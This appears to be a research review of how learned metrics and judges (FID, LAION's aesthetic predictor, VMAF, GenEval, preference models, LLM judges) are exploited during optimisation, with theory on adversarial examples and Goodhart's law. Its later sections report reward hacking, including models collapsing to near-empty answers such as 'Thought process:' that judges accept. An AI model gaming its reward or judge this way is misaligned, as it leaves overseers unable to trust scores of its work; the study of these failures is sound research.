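Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people altered photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds. The alterations, designed to make classifiers mistake a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake, changed colour values by up to 32 levels out of 256. People noticed the changes but could still recognise the animal given time. In the brief viewings, they made more mistakes than when the same alteration was applied upside down, so image noise alone does not explain the effect.

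In another test, people had to choose between two answers, neither of which matched the photograph. They might see an altered aeroplane and have to choose between "cat" and "dog", for example. Each alteration was designed to produce one of the two answers, and people chose that answer more often than chance in all three groups of images.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) studied smaller changes and unlimited viewing time. In their main experiments, people saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. About 390 people took part in each experiment. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference measured in standard deviations. The brief-viewing figures come from their analysis of an experiment that appears to be the one by Elsayed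 and colleagues.

| Viewing time | Largest change, in levels | Result | Cohen's d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 63 or 71 milliseconds | 32 | Error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with flipped alterations | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 32 | Errors on cats and dogs 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control | 0.45 |
| Unlimited, two versions side by side | 2 | About 52% chose the version predicted by the networks | 0.18 |

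Veerabadran and colleagues caution that the larger alterations may partly hide the animal, which could explain some of the errors. This explanation is less plausible for a change of two levels. In the experiment that gave the 52%, they asked people different questions about the same pair, such as which version looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. The answers changed with the question, so people were not simply choosing the sharper picture. The effect was still much smaller than on a neural network that had not been used to make the alterations, which chose as predicted 85.3% of the time.

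*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes earlier claims that people and networks interpret adversarial images alike. In its experiments, agreement fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and of possible answers. People often seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. This is a good reason to doubt broad claims of similarity, but guessing from the available answers cannot easily explain why a preference between two versions of one photograph reverses when the question changes.

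On a leaderboard like Arena's, steadily winning 52% of votes would be worth about 14 points, similar to the margin of error on the new generators' scores. The effect on real votes is probably smaller, because voters usually compare two quite different pictures, while these experiments forced a choice between nearly identical ones and asked about resemblance, not preference. However, neither study optimised pictures against people's own answers, and doing so might produce stronger effects.

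Inattention is probably a greater risk at present. Someone choosing a favourite picture may not notice that a hand has the wrong number of fingers, and a preference model trained on such choices can learn to overlook the same defect. The people who labelled Hong and colleagues' pairs were looking for defects, and the preference models, trained on people's general choices, often disagreed with them. When checking a generator after training, it would help to ask some reviewers which picture they prefer and others to search each picture for errors.

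## Metrics as targets for research fields and industries

People can optimise a metric without training any model on it. A team builds several versions of an image generator, scores them all and writes a paper about the one with the highest score. Papers that beat the previous best score attract attention, and other teams build on their designs. This amounts to an evolutionary search that passes on whatever raised the score, whether or not the pictures improved, so a field can exploit a metric without anyone intending to.

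Repeated selection accumulates a metric's systematic errors more than its random ones. If a team trains 100 equally good versions of a model and their measured FIDs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best will score about 0.25 below the average, but this advantage disappears when someone measures it again on fresh images. If one version instead lowers FID by matching the share of bow ties in the reference photographs, that advantage remains when FID is measured again, and the next team inherits it.

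### FIDs below those of real photographs

In 2018, two years after Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score, Barratt and Sharma called it the most widely used metric for image generators. They pointed out that switching between versions of Inception could change a score enough to account for some claims of a new state of the art. They also cited a comparison that found no clear winner among generators when each had enough computation for tuning.

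FID, introduced in 2017, became the standard metric for research on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues write that the field has spent nearly a decade performing "gradient descent" on it. They generated 50,000 images with each of many published models and scored them all the same way. The table also includes their six-network average, on which real validation photographs score 1.

| Images | FID | Six-network average |
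| --- | --- | --- |
| SiT-XL/2 | 2.12 | 8.44 |
| MAR-H | 1.56 | 5.61 |
| Drift-L, pixel version | 1.43 | 10.51 |
| REPA-E | 1.17 | 3.04 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 3.57 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |

The last four generators have better FIDs than the validation photographs, but all four are much worse on the six-network average. Like Chen's noise, the generators have an advantage because they learned from the photographs FID uses as its reference, whereas the validation photographs are a separate sample.

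People can still tell generated images from real photographs. The best generator in Yang and colleagues' survey lost to real photographs even though its FID, 0.77, was less than half the photographs' own. In early experiments, the researchers also repeatedly produced generators with FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1 whose pictures looked poor.

Stability AI reported a similar disagreement in its 2023 paper on SDXL, a new version of its text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion. People clearly preferred SDXL's pictures to those of versions 1.5 and 2.1, but its FID was worse than either's, so a team that chose models by FID alone would have kept an older version. The disagreement arose partly because users wanted attractive pictures, while FID measured resemblance to the reference images, which were everyday photographs.

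ImageNet researchers still report FID in 2026, but evaluators of text-to-image models rely more on vision-language models that answer questions about each picture. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes several such methods, including one that breaks the prompt into many small questions and another that asks a single question containing the whole prompt. Developers also use human votes, such as those on Arena. New benchmarks may become targets too. The full title of *WeGenBench* (2026), for example, presents it as a diagnostic benchmark "towards Text-to-Image Model Optimization".

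### LAION's aesthetic filter

A learned metric can also influence generators when it is used to select their training data. In 2022 LAION ran its aesthetic predictor over LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion captioned images from the web, and kept the roughly 1.2 billion that had an English caption and a predicted score of at least 4.5. A stricter subset, with scores of at least 6.5, has about 625,000 images.

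*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on the filtered images. Developers now disclose less about their data, so it is hard to tell how much newer generators depend on these images. Researchers also use the same predictor to evaluate generated pictures. A generator trained on images that the predictor rated highly will tend to score well on it, so a high aesthetic score is not independent evidence of quality.

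Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings behind the predictor to three datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Median ratings per image | Raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVA | 255,530 | 201 | Members of an English-language photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The contest members rated photographs against a theme, and photographs entered under themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor learned each photograph's average score without its theme, although AVA's creators had found that unconventional photographs tended to divide the raters. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, chose the predictor's design by looking at its results and gave the three datasets equal weight because that suited his "subjective taste".

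Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art to see which kinds it scored highly. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 177 came from the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian collections. In a second collection, 208 of 214 works by the cityscape painter Edouard Cortès scored 6.5 or more, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. In LAION's own data, captions that mention women were more common above this threshold than chance would predict, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less common.

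Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favours realism and reproduces an "imperial" and a male gaze. The evidence that it favours realism is strong, but the evidence of cultural bias is harder to interpret because the predictor also gives low scores to photographs of objects. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department (4.29), below art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania (4.71).

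The predictor is not necessarily wrong to rank Cortès above Picasso, since the contest members might have done the same. But the filter passes a small group's taste on to every generator trained on the data it selects, including generators whose users have different tastes.

### VMAF and sharpened video

VMAF, Netflix's learned metric for video quality, gave companies a similar target. Netflix released it as open-source software in June 2016, according to Streaming Learning Center's *Best Practices for Netflix's VMAF Metric*. VMAF compares a processed video with the original by computing several features for each frame and combining them with a model fitted to viewers' ratings. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VMAF v1*, call it a de facto standard for evaluating video encoding. Companies that sell compression software therefore have a reason to look for easy ways to raise their VMAF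 scores.

In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019), Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues found two ways to raise a video's VMAF score, sharpening the video and increasing its contrast before compression. Adjusting the contrast raised one video's score from 68 to 74, while its score on SSIM, an older hand-designed measure of similarity, fell from 0.88 to 0.86. Sharpening did not work on every video, and the researchers judged the results by eye.

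Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021), in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, added a test with 114 viewers. Their alterations raised the VMAF scores of six videos by an average of 46%, but viewers chose the original 58.3% of the time in direct comparisons. Viewers did like one method of adjusting tones, so enhancement sometimes improves a video.

Netflix's Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, explains why the scores rise. One of VMAF's features, VIF, estimates how much of the original's visible information survives. For a single patch of a frame, it is

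VIF = log₂( 1 + g²S / (N + V) ) / log₂( 1 + S/N ),

where S is the strength of the original detail, N is noise in human vision, V is noise added by processing, and g is the change in contrast. An identical copy has g = 1 and V = 0, so its VIF is 1. Compression usually reduces g. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 gives g = 1.5 without adding noise, and if S is ten times N, VIF rises to 1.32. The altered patch scores higher than a perfect copy.

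Li's variant, VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), caps g at 1 and limits a second feature similarly. He tested it on one frame, turning off VMAF's usual ceiling of 100 to show the full effect.

| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast increased by histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed with libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
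| Compressed with libaom, tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The last row shows software that people could use. Google had added a mode to the open-source video encoder libaom that preprocesses video to raise its VMAF score. Siniukov and colleagues cite a paper in which such preprocessing cut the data needed for a given VMAF score by 37.9%, compared with 4.7% from improving the compression alone. On NEG, the tuned version of Li's frame scores lower than the ordinary one.

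In Li's tests on ordinary compression, NEG matched viewers' ratings about as closely as the original VMAF did. But people can still raise NEG scores deliberately. Siniukov and colleagues increased them by 5.9% on average, and by up to 23.6%, with a mixture of sharpening and brightness correction. Viewers had rated that mixture worst when the researchers tuned it for the original VMAF.

Training directly on NEG did more damage. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the decoders of three neural image-compression systems on it. One system's NEG score rose from 79.8 to 85.1, but its average squared pixel error grew to nearly 60 times the original. Horizontal lines covered its pictures, and the other two systems produced checkerboard patterns.

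Combining NEG with two older measures limited the damage. When the researchers fine-tuned the same system's encoder instead, the combination kept about three-fifths of the gain in NEG and lost little pixel accuracy. They did not test the results with viewers, but the lines and checkerboards are visible defects.

In June 2026 Netflix released a new version of VMAF. According to Bampis and colleagues, the old version could score video with artifacts such as blockiness too highly, so they added a feature that measures unwanted additions to the picture. That feature may also penalise lines and checkerboards. NEG is now on by default, according to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, a summary of Netflix's announcement.

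### Benchmark drift

A metric can also become less accurate because generators change. *GenEval*, the 2023 benchmark that several of the training experiments used as a reward, relies on an object detector. The original paper reported that its scores agreed strongly with human judgments. Kamath and colleagues tested whether that was still true by collecting 23,226 human judgments on eight generators.

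| Generator | GenEval score | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval's object detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people. It is less reliable on images from newer generators, which show objects in other ways. GenEval ranks Bagel above Gemini, which people rank first. Its error for Gemini is nearly 18 points, far larger than the gains of two or three points that papers often report.

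This drift lowers the scores of good pictures, so it is not itself an exploit, but it can encourage one if developers start to favour generators that draw objects the way COCO shows them. When a language model added detail to the prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's pictures, but only 82.1% passed GenEval. The generators that He and colleagues trained on GenEval scored about 95% on it, so they had probably learned in part to draw what the detector recognises.

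More recent evidence points the same way. *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a method for following complex prompts, had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 of its pictures that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190. The check covered only failures, so it could not find pictures that GenEval had wrongly passed. GPT-5.5 may also be too lenient.

*GenEval 2* uses harder prompts, with up to ten objects, attributes and relations, and a vision-language model that checks each of these elements separately. By human judgment, the best generator tested got only 35.8% of the prompts entirely right. Kamath and colleagues expect separate checks to drift less than a single question about the whole prompt, but they don't guarantee it and recommend regular audits against human judgments.

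### Whether flawed metrics drove real progress

Defenders of shared metrics can point to much better pictures. On GenEval's original prompts, human scores rose from 42.5% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 93.1% for Gemini, a larger gain than in the benchmark's own scores. The FID results also reflect real improvement. Between SiT-XL/2 and BAR-L, FID fell by about half and the six-network average by more than half. If researchers had only been exploiting Inception's features, the results on the other networks would probably not have improved so much.

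It is harder to show that the metrics caused this progress. Generators also gained from more data, more computing power and new designs, and no comparable field went without shared metrics. FID may even have slowed some work, since Stein and colleagues found that it often ranked older designs ahead of diffusion models that people considered more realistic.

Shared metrics probably helped most when generators differed widely. GenEval correctly placed Qwen-Image far ahead of Stable Diffusion 2.1, when the gap by human judgment was 50 points, but failed to rank Bagel and Gemini correctly when the gap was about five. Frontier developers usually have to choose between models of similar quality, and competing for the top score also gives them the strongest incentive to exploit a metric's errors.

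## Explanations of why learned judges can be exploited

Researchers explain these exploits in two broad ways. In work on adversarial examples, they look for a weakness in how neural networks process images. They also cite Goodhart's law, which concerns any imperfect measure, whether or not a neural network computes it.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial perturbations work because neural networks are too close to linear. Suppose a judge multiplies each of a picture's n colour values by a weight and adds up the results, so that its score is the dot product w · x. A small change η to the picture then changes the score by w · η. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

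w · η = ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of the weights.

A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If a linear classifier's weights average 0.01 in size and each value moves by one step out of 255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, that is enough to raise the probability of "ostrich" from 5% to 95%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the score by only about 0.015, because their sum grows with the square root of the number of values instead of the number itself.

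Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving each pixel by a quarter of the range between black and white raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits. The same one-step attack fools deep networks. These are not linear overall, but researchers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train.

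*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this linear explanation the generally accepted one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that networks bend more between a photograph and its altered version than in a random direction. That refutes the assumption that a network is exactly linear near a photograph. But small changes can still add up along a bent path if the score keeps rising, so a weaker form of the argument may hold.

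Local linearity explains adversarial perturbations and some of the noise that scores highly. It may also explain how CycleGAN could hide a photograph in changes too faint to see. A related argument applies to exaggeration, because the LAION predictor is linear in CLIP's features. Local linearity doesn't explain why written words, which are large and visible, can change a judge's output, or why a judge fails to penalize extra fingers.

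### Real patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers rely on real patterns that people cannot see. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the correct label y, meaning that the average of y · f(x) is positive. The feature is robust if this average stays positive after an adversary slightly changes each image to lower it. Many useful features are not robust, and training for accuracy does not favour a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well.

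To test this, they altered each training photograph imperceptibly so that a standard classifier assigned it a wrong class, and then labelled it with that class. For example, a photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "horse". They trained new networks on these images and tested the networks on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
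| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class replaced by a fixed other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where the network was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing. If every dog in training has the label "horse", a network that learns from visible shapes should call every dog in the test a horse. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real horses.

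If networks trained on similar photographs learn similar patterns, that would explain why one perturbation often fools several of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with fixed replacement classes. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the alterations in the experiment with random classes had also slightly strengthened some robust features of the new class. A simple classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on those images. With fixed replacement classes it reached only 6.8%, below chance, so this flaw does not undermine the more surprising result from the fixed-class experiment.

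Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. He searched for image changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. Only 0.8% of these attacks fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for the standard method, and networks trained on the altered images learned nothing about the true classes. In another test, he gave a network the simple task of telling black images from white ones, but mislabelled a tenth of the training images. The network memorised the errors, and tiny changes to the images then reversed almost all its answers. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features.

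Whether a pattern that is useful to one network is useful to another also depends on how the networks learned. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted non-robust features from an ordinary classifier and robust ones from an adversarially trained classifier. They used each kind to train networks by four methods, three of which need no labels. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features reached at least 79% of the accuracy that the same method achieved with normal photographs, while those trained on non-robust features reached as little as 31%. Attacks also transferred poorly between methods. A held-out judge is therefore more likely to catch this kind of exploit if it learned by a different method from the judge used in training.

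A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has numbers to store them, so the features overlap. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), the classifier ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. Suppose 200 unrelated features each overlap slightly with "ostrich", so that activating one by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the ostrich feature. Photographs rarely activate many of these features together, but an attack that activates all 200 by 0.1 adds 1 to the ostrich feature.

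Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks that stored 100 features in 20 units. Networks whose features overlapped more were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet-18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training and had to measure overlap indirectly. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combines the two accounts, arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, leaving fewer to overlap, but still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

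Kim and Sim treat the exploitation of preference models as a form of adversarial attack. That description fits changes too small to see, but not visible ones such as oversaturated colour. Written words are an intermediate case. They are visible, but a sign with the word "bakery" does help predict what a photograph shows, so a judge that relies on it has learned a real regularity.

### Goodhart's law

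In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Image case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score | The top-scoring picture of 1,000 is usually worse than its score suggests |
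| Extremal | The relationship between score and target breaks down at extreme values | Training on an aesthetic predictor until every animal looks alike |
| Causal | Optimisation changes something that accompanies quality but does not cause it | Leftover noise that a judge mistakes for fine texture |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals manipulates the score | Players who wrote out the prompt in paint.wtf |

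The extremal variant has two causes. A judge may be a simplification that is accurate only over the range of its data, like the straight line fitted to people's liking for saturation. FID's use of means and covariances is a deliberate simplification of the same kind. Alternatively, the relationship may change, as it does when a search moves from photographs to static.

The causal example comes from *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for image generators. It describes an analysis in which too much randomness during sampling leaves noise in the finished picture, which judges may score as texture. In photographs, fine detail and high ratings probably share a cause, such as a skilled photographer, but adding noise imitates the detail without the skill. Gao and colleagues give an equivalent example for text, where informative answers tend to be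 long but padding an answer does not make it informative.

The adversarial variant requires an agent with goals of its own. The causal variant better describes the generator that wrote "sixx ttutttas", because there is no evidence that it had a goal beyond what training reinforced. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments, because they considered the models too weak for such strategies.

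Blind spots fit Goodhart's law less neatly. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss cases where a goal depends on several factors but the metric reflects only some of them, which describes a judge whose score depends on lighting but not on hands. With that addition, Goodhart's law covers all five patterns. But it is less specific than the explanations based on networks, and no one could have used it to predict that the word "trash" could fool CLIP.

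### How much of a high score is quality

In a simple model of the regressional variant, a picture's score is J = H + e, where the quality H and the judge's error e are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. J then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest score among 1,000 pictures averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of J, so on average only half of that score, 2.3, is quality.

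A perfect judge would have chosen a picture with a quality of 3.24, so the error lowers the chosen picture's quality by nearly a point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to deal with, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Here the correction is to halve every score, which removes the exaggeration but doesn't change the ranking, so the judge still chooses the same picture.

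If the error has a heavy tail, extreme errors are much more common. In a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the probability of an error above a large value x is about 1.1/x³, so doubling x makes such an error only eight times less likely. The table gives the average score and quality of the winning picture.

| Pictures sampled | Score, normal error | Quality, normal error | Score, heavy-tailed error | Quality, heavy-tailed error |
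| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 140 | 0.03 |

A larger search finds a better picture when the error is normal, but a worse picture with ten times the score when the error is heavy-tailed. A winner that scores 140 is almost always an ordinary picture with an enormous error, because quality is normally distributed and practically never exceeds 6, while an error of 140 is merely rare. The heavy-tailed error also has a larger variance, 3, but that is not the main reason the picture is worse. With normal error of the same variance, the winner among 1,000 samples would still have a quality of 1.6.

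*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds the same contrast more generally. Normally distributed error weakens the link between score and goal, but if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is meant to keep a generator away from such extremes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail. If the scores of the original generator's outputs have a finite mean and a heavy upper tail, another generator can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. If quality is light-tailed, the new generator's average quality may be no higher than the original's.

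In the heavy-tailed example, the original generator makes a picture that scores above 100,000 about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A new generator that makes one in every 10,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves the same, would have an average score about 15 points higher, though its average quality would be practically unchanged. Its KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.002, whereas choosing the better of two pictures from the original generator gives a divergence of 0.19.

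This result holds even if quality and error are not independent, but it assumes that the score depends only on the finished output and that the model's choice fully determines each step of generation, as when a language model adds a word. Diffusion training that treats each denoising step as a choice seems to meet these conditions. The theorem shows that such generators exist, but it does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the problem. Many image judges return a bounded score, such as a cosine similarity or a probability.

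If error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty instead raises quality without limit. Light-tailed error does not guarantee this if it depends on quality. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, a judge scores very good and very bad pictures exactly right, but makes unbiased, normally distributed errors about those in between. Selecting for ever higher scores then yields pictures of average quality, because a very high score is more likely to come from a large error about an ordinary picture than from a very good picture.

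Kwa and colleagues also examined two judges of text, whose scores appeared mostly light-tailed. They searched for strings that one judge would overrate, and found only strings that were extremely unlikely under the original language model. Producing one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13, for a gain of less than 0.03 points. By the same reasoning, a KL penalty should work well against pixel noise, which an image generator almost never produces, and less well against glossy skin, which it produces often. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality, rather than heavy tails, explains why quality falls in experiments with text. Such dependence probably also explains oversaturated pictures, since a judge that scores vivid colour highly makes its largest errors on pictures that are too vivid.

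### Would a larger judge end the problem?

The explanations imply different answers.

| Explanation | Likely effect of a larger judge trained on more data |
| --- | --- |
| Local linearity | Little, unless training also penalises sensitivity to small changes |
| Non-robust features | Little, because more photographs contain the same patterns |
| Memorised errors, as in Nakkiran's test | A large improvement |
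| Superposition | Unclear, because a larger network has more room but may also learn more features |
| Regressional Goodhart | Smaller errors, but never none |
| Extremal Goodhart | An improvement only if the new data include the kinds of pictures that optimisation produces |

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on pictures with masks, corruption, unusual styles and other changes. The attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. If the trend for data held, going from 1.2 million training images to 22 billion would reduce the success rate only from about 36% to 23%. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects are hard to separate.

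The choice of data mattered too. The best model, a version of DINOv2, had a rate of 10.3%, slightly better than the rates of SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy on a ten-class version of the task, even with the heaviest masks. None of these attacks used a model's gradients, so a search aimed at a particular judge would probably succeed more often. Zimmerli and colleagues cite an earlier study of gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, in which accuracy levelled off near 90% as models and data grew, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people.

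*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim for scale. Its judges have 1 to 26 billion parameters and return the probability that a picture is better than a reference picture. The paper reports that larger judges led to better pictures and less exploitation. The main evidence for less exploitation is that scores stayed more varied late in training. This suggests that the generator had not collapsed into one kind of picture, but it doesn't rule out an exploit that takes many forms. Size was not the only factor, because at 2 billion parameters scores also stayed more varied with this design than with a conventional one.

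*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* proposes that judges that predict human choices poorly are easier to exploit. On its test data, CLIP was right 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, and two newer judges, ICT and HP, 87.6% and 88.5%. Some of the test pairs come from the dataset that always ranks the more detailed picture first, which favours judges trained on that rule. The two newer judges also disagreed despite their high accuracy. ICT's score rose by 6.2% during training on CLIP alone, while HP's fell by 4.4%. The pictures may have matched their prompts better while becoming less attractive, or ICT may share some of CLIP's weaknesses.

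The evidence suggests that larger judges are harder to exploit but still exploitable. Two causes of exploitation would remain even if a judge made far fewer errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that the generator keeps learning while the judge stays fixed, which gives the generator time to find the remaining errors. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* shows that the highest score a good picture can reach varies from prompt to prompt. A picture of a foggy field may reach its limit long before a picture of a dragon does, and if training keeps pushing both scores up, the field's score can then rise only through the judge's errors.

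## The same patterns in judges of text

Developers of language models use learned judges much as developers of image generators do. Some judges are preference models trained on people's choices between two answers, and others are ordinary language models given written grading instructions. If the five patterns come from optimising learned scores in general, they should appear with both kinds. Experiments support most of these predictions, but text has no close counterpart to statistic matching, and the best-known evidence for a blind spot has serious flaws.

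### The measured rise and fall

To find the point where optimisation stops helping, researchers need to know the target's value at every stage, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a preference model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against one proxy at a time. The proxy's score is J and the gold model's score is H, so both are known for every answer.

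Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and let H be 0 for the original. These formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: H = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: H = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast H rises and β how soon it turns down. With best-of-n, H peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, H peaks at about 150 samples and returns to zero at about 24 million, so best-of-n with a judge like this one is unlikely to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

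For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the proxy while β fell, so the decline began later with larger proxies. Proxies of any size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not.

The image runs follow a similar course. In PRDP's experiment with the LAION predictor, the held-out PickScore rose under the strongest KL penalty and then fell below its starting value as the penalty weakened, while the aesthetic score kept rising. PickScore is an imperfect measure of human preference, which may have started to fall at a different point. The gold model is imperfect too, because it belongs to the same GPT-3 family as the proxies and so cannot reveal errors that the whole family shares. Gao and colleagues also point out that their design leaves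 out any gap between the labels and what people want.

Later researchers extended the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained language models directly on preference data, with no separate judge, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred their outputs. The reinforcement-learning formula still fitted, with half the error of a quadratic curve. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law also includes the amount of preference data and accounts for 97 to 99% of the variation in their results.

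One remedy is to pause training periodically, collect fresh labels on the current model's answers and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance in k such rounds leaves H higher by β · d · log k, but they derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. Another remedy is to combine several judges in an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues, who had found that judges with the same pretraining share errors, concluded that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

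### Near-empty answers

An empty answer that a judge marks correct is the closest thing in text to television static that a classifier labels a lion. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) came across such answers when a training run collapsed. They were training a model on questions with known answers, and a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with the reference answer and returned yes or no. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, or word pieces, and consisted of phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting.

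Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such responses to a range of judges. None of the ten contains an answer, so every acceptance is an error. These are the acceptance rates for two of them on a set of factual and common-sense questions:

| Judge | A single space | "Thought process:" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-70B | 76.8% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 28.9% |
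| o1 | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The larger Qwen model did far worse than the smaller one. Asking judges to reason before deciding, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help. The judges had seen blank spaces before, but a blank space is unusual as an answer to be graded. One possible explanation is that a capable judge solves the problem itself, finds that its solution agrees with the reference, and accepts the response without considering it. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question from the judge's instructions made the errors much rarer, which fits this explanation.

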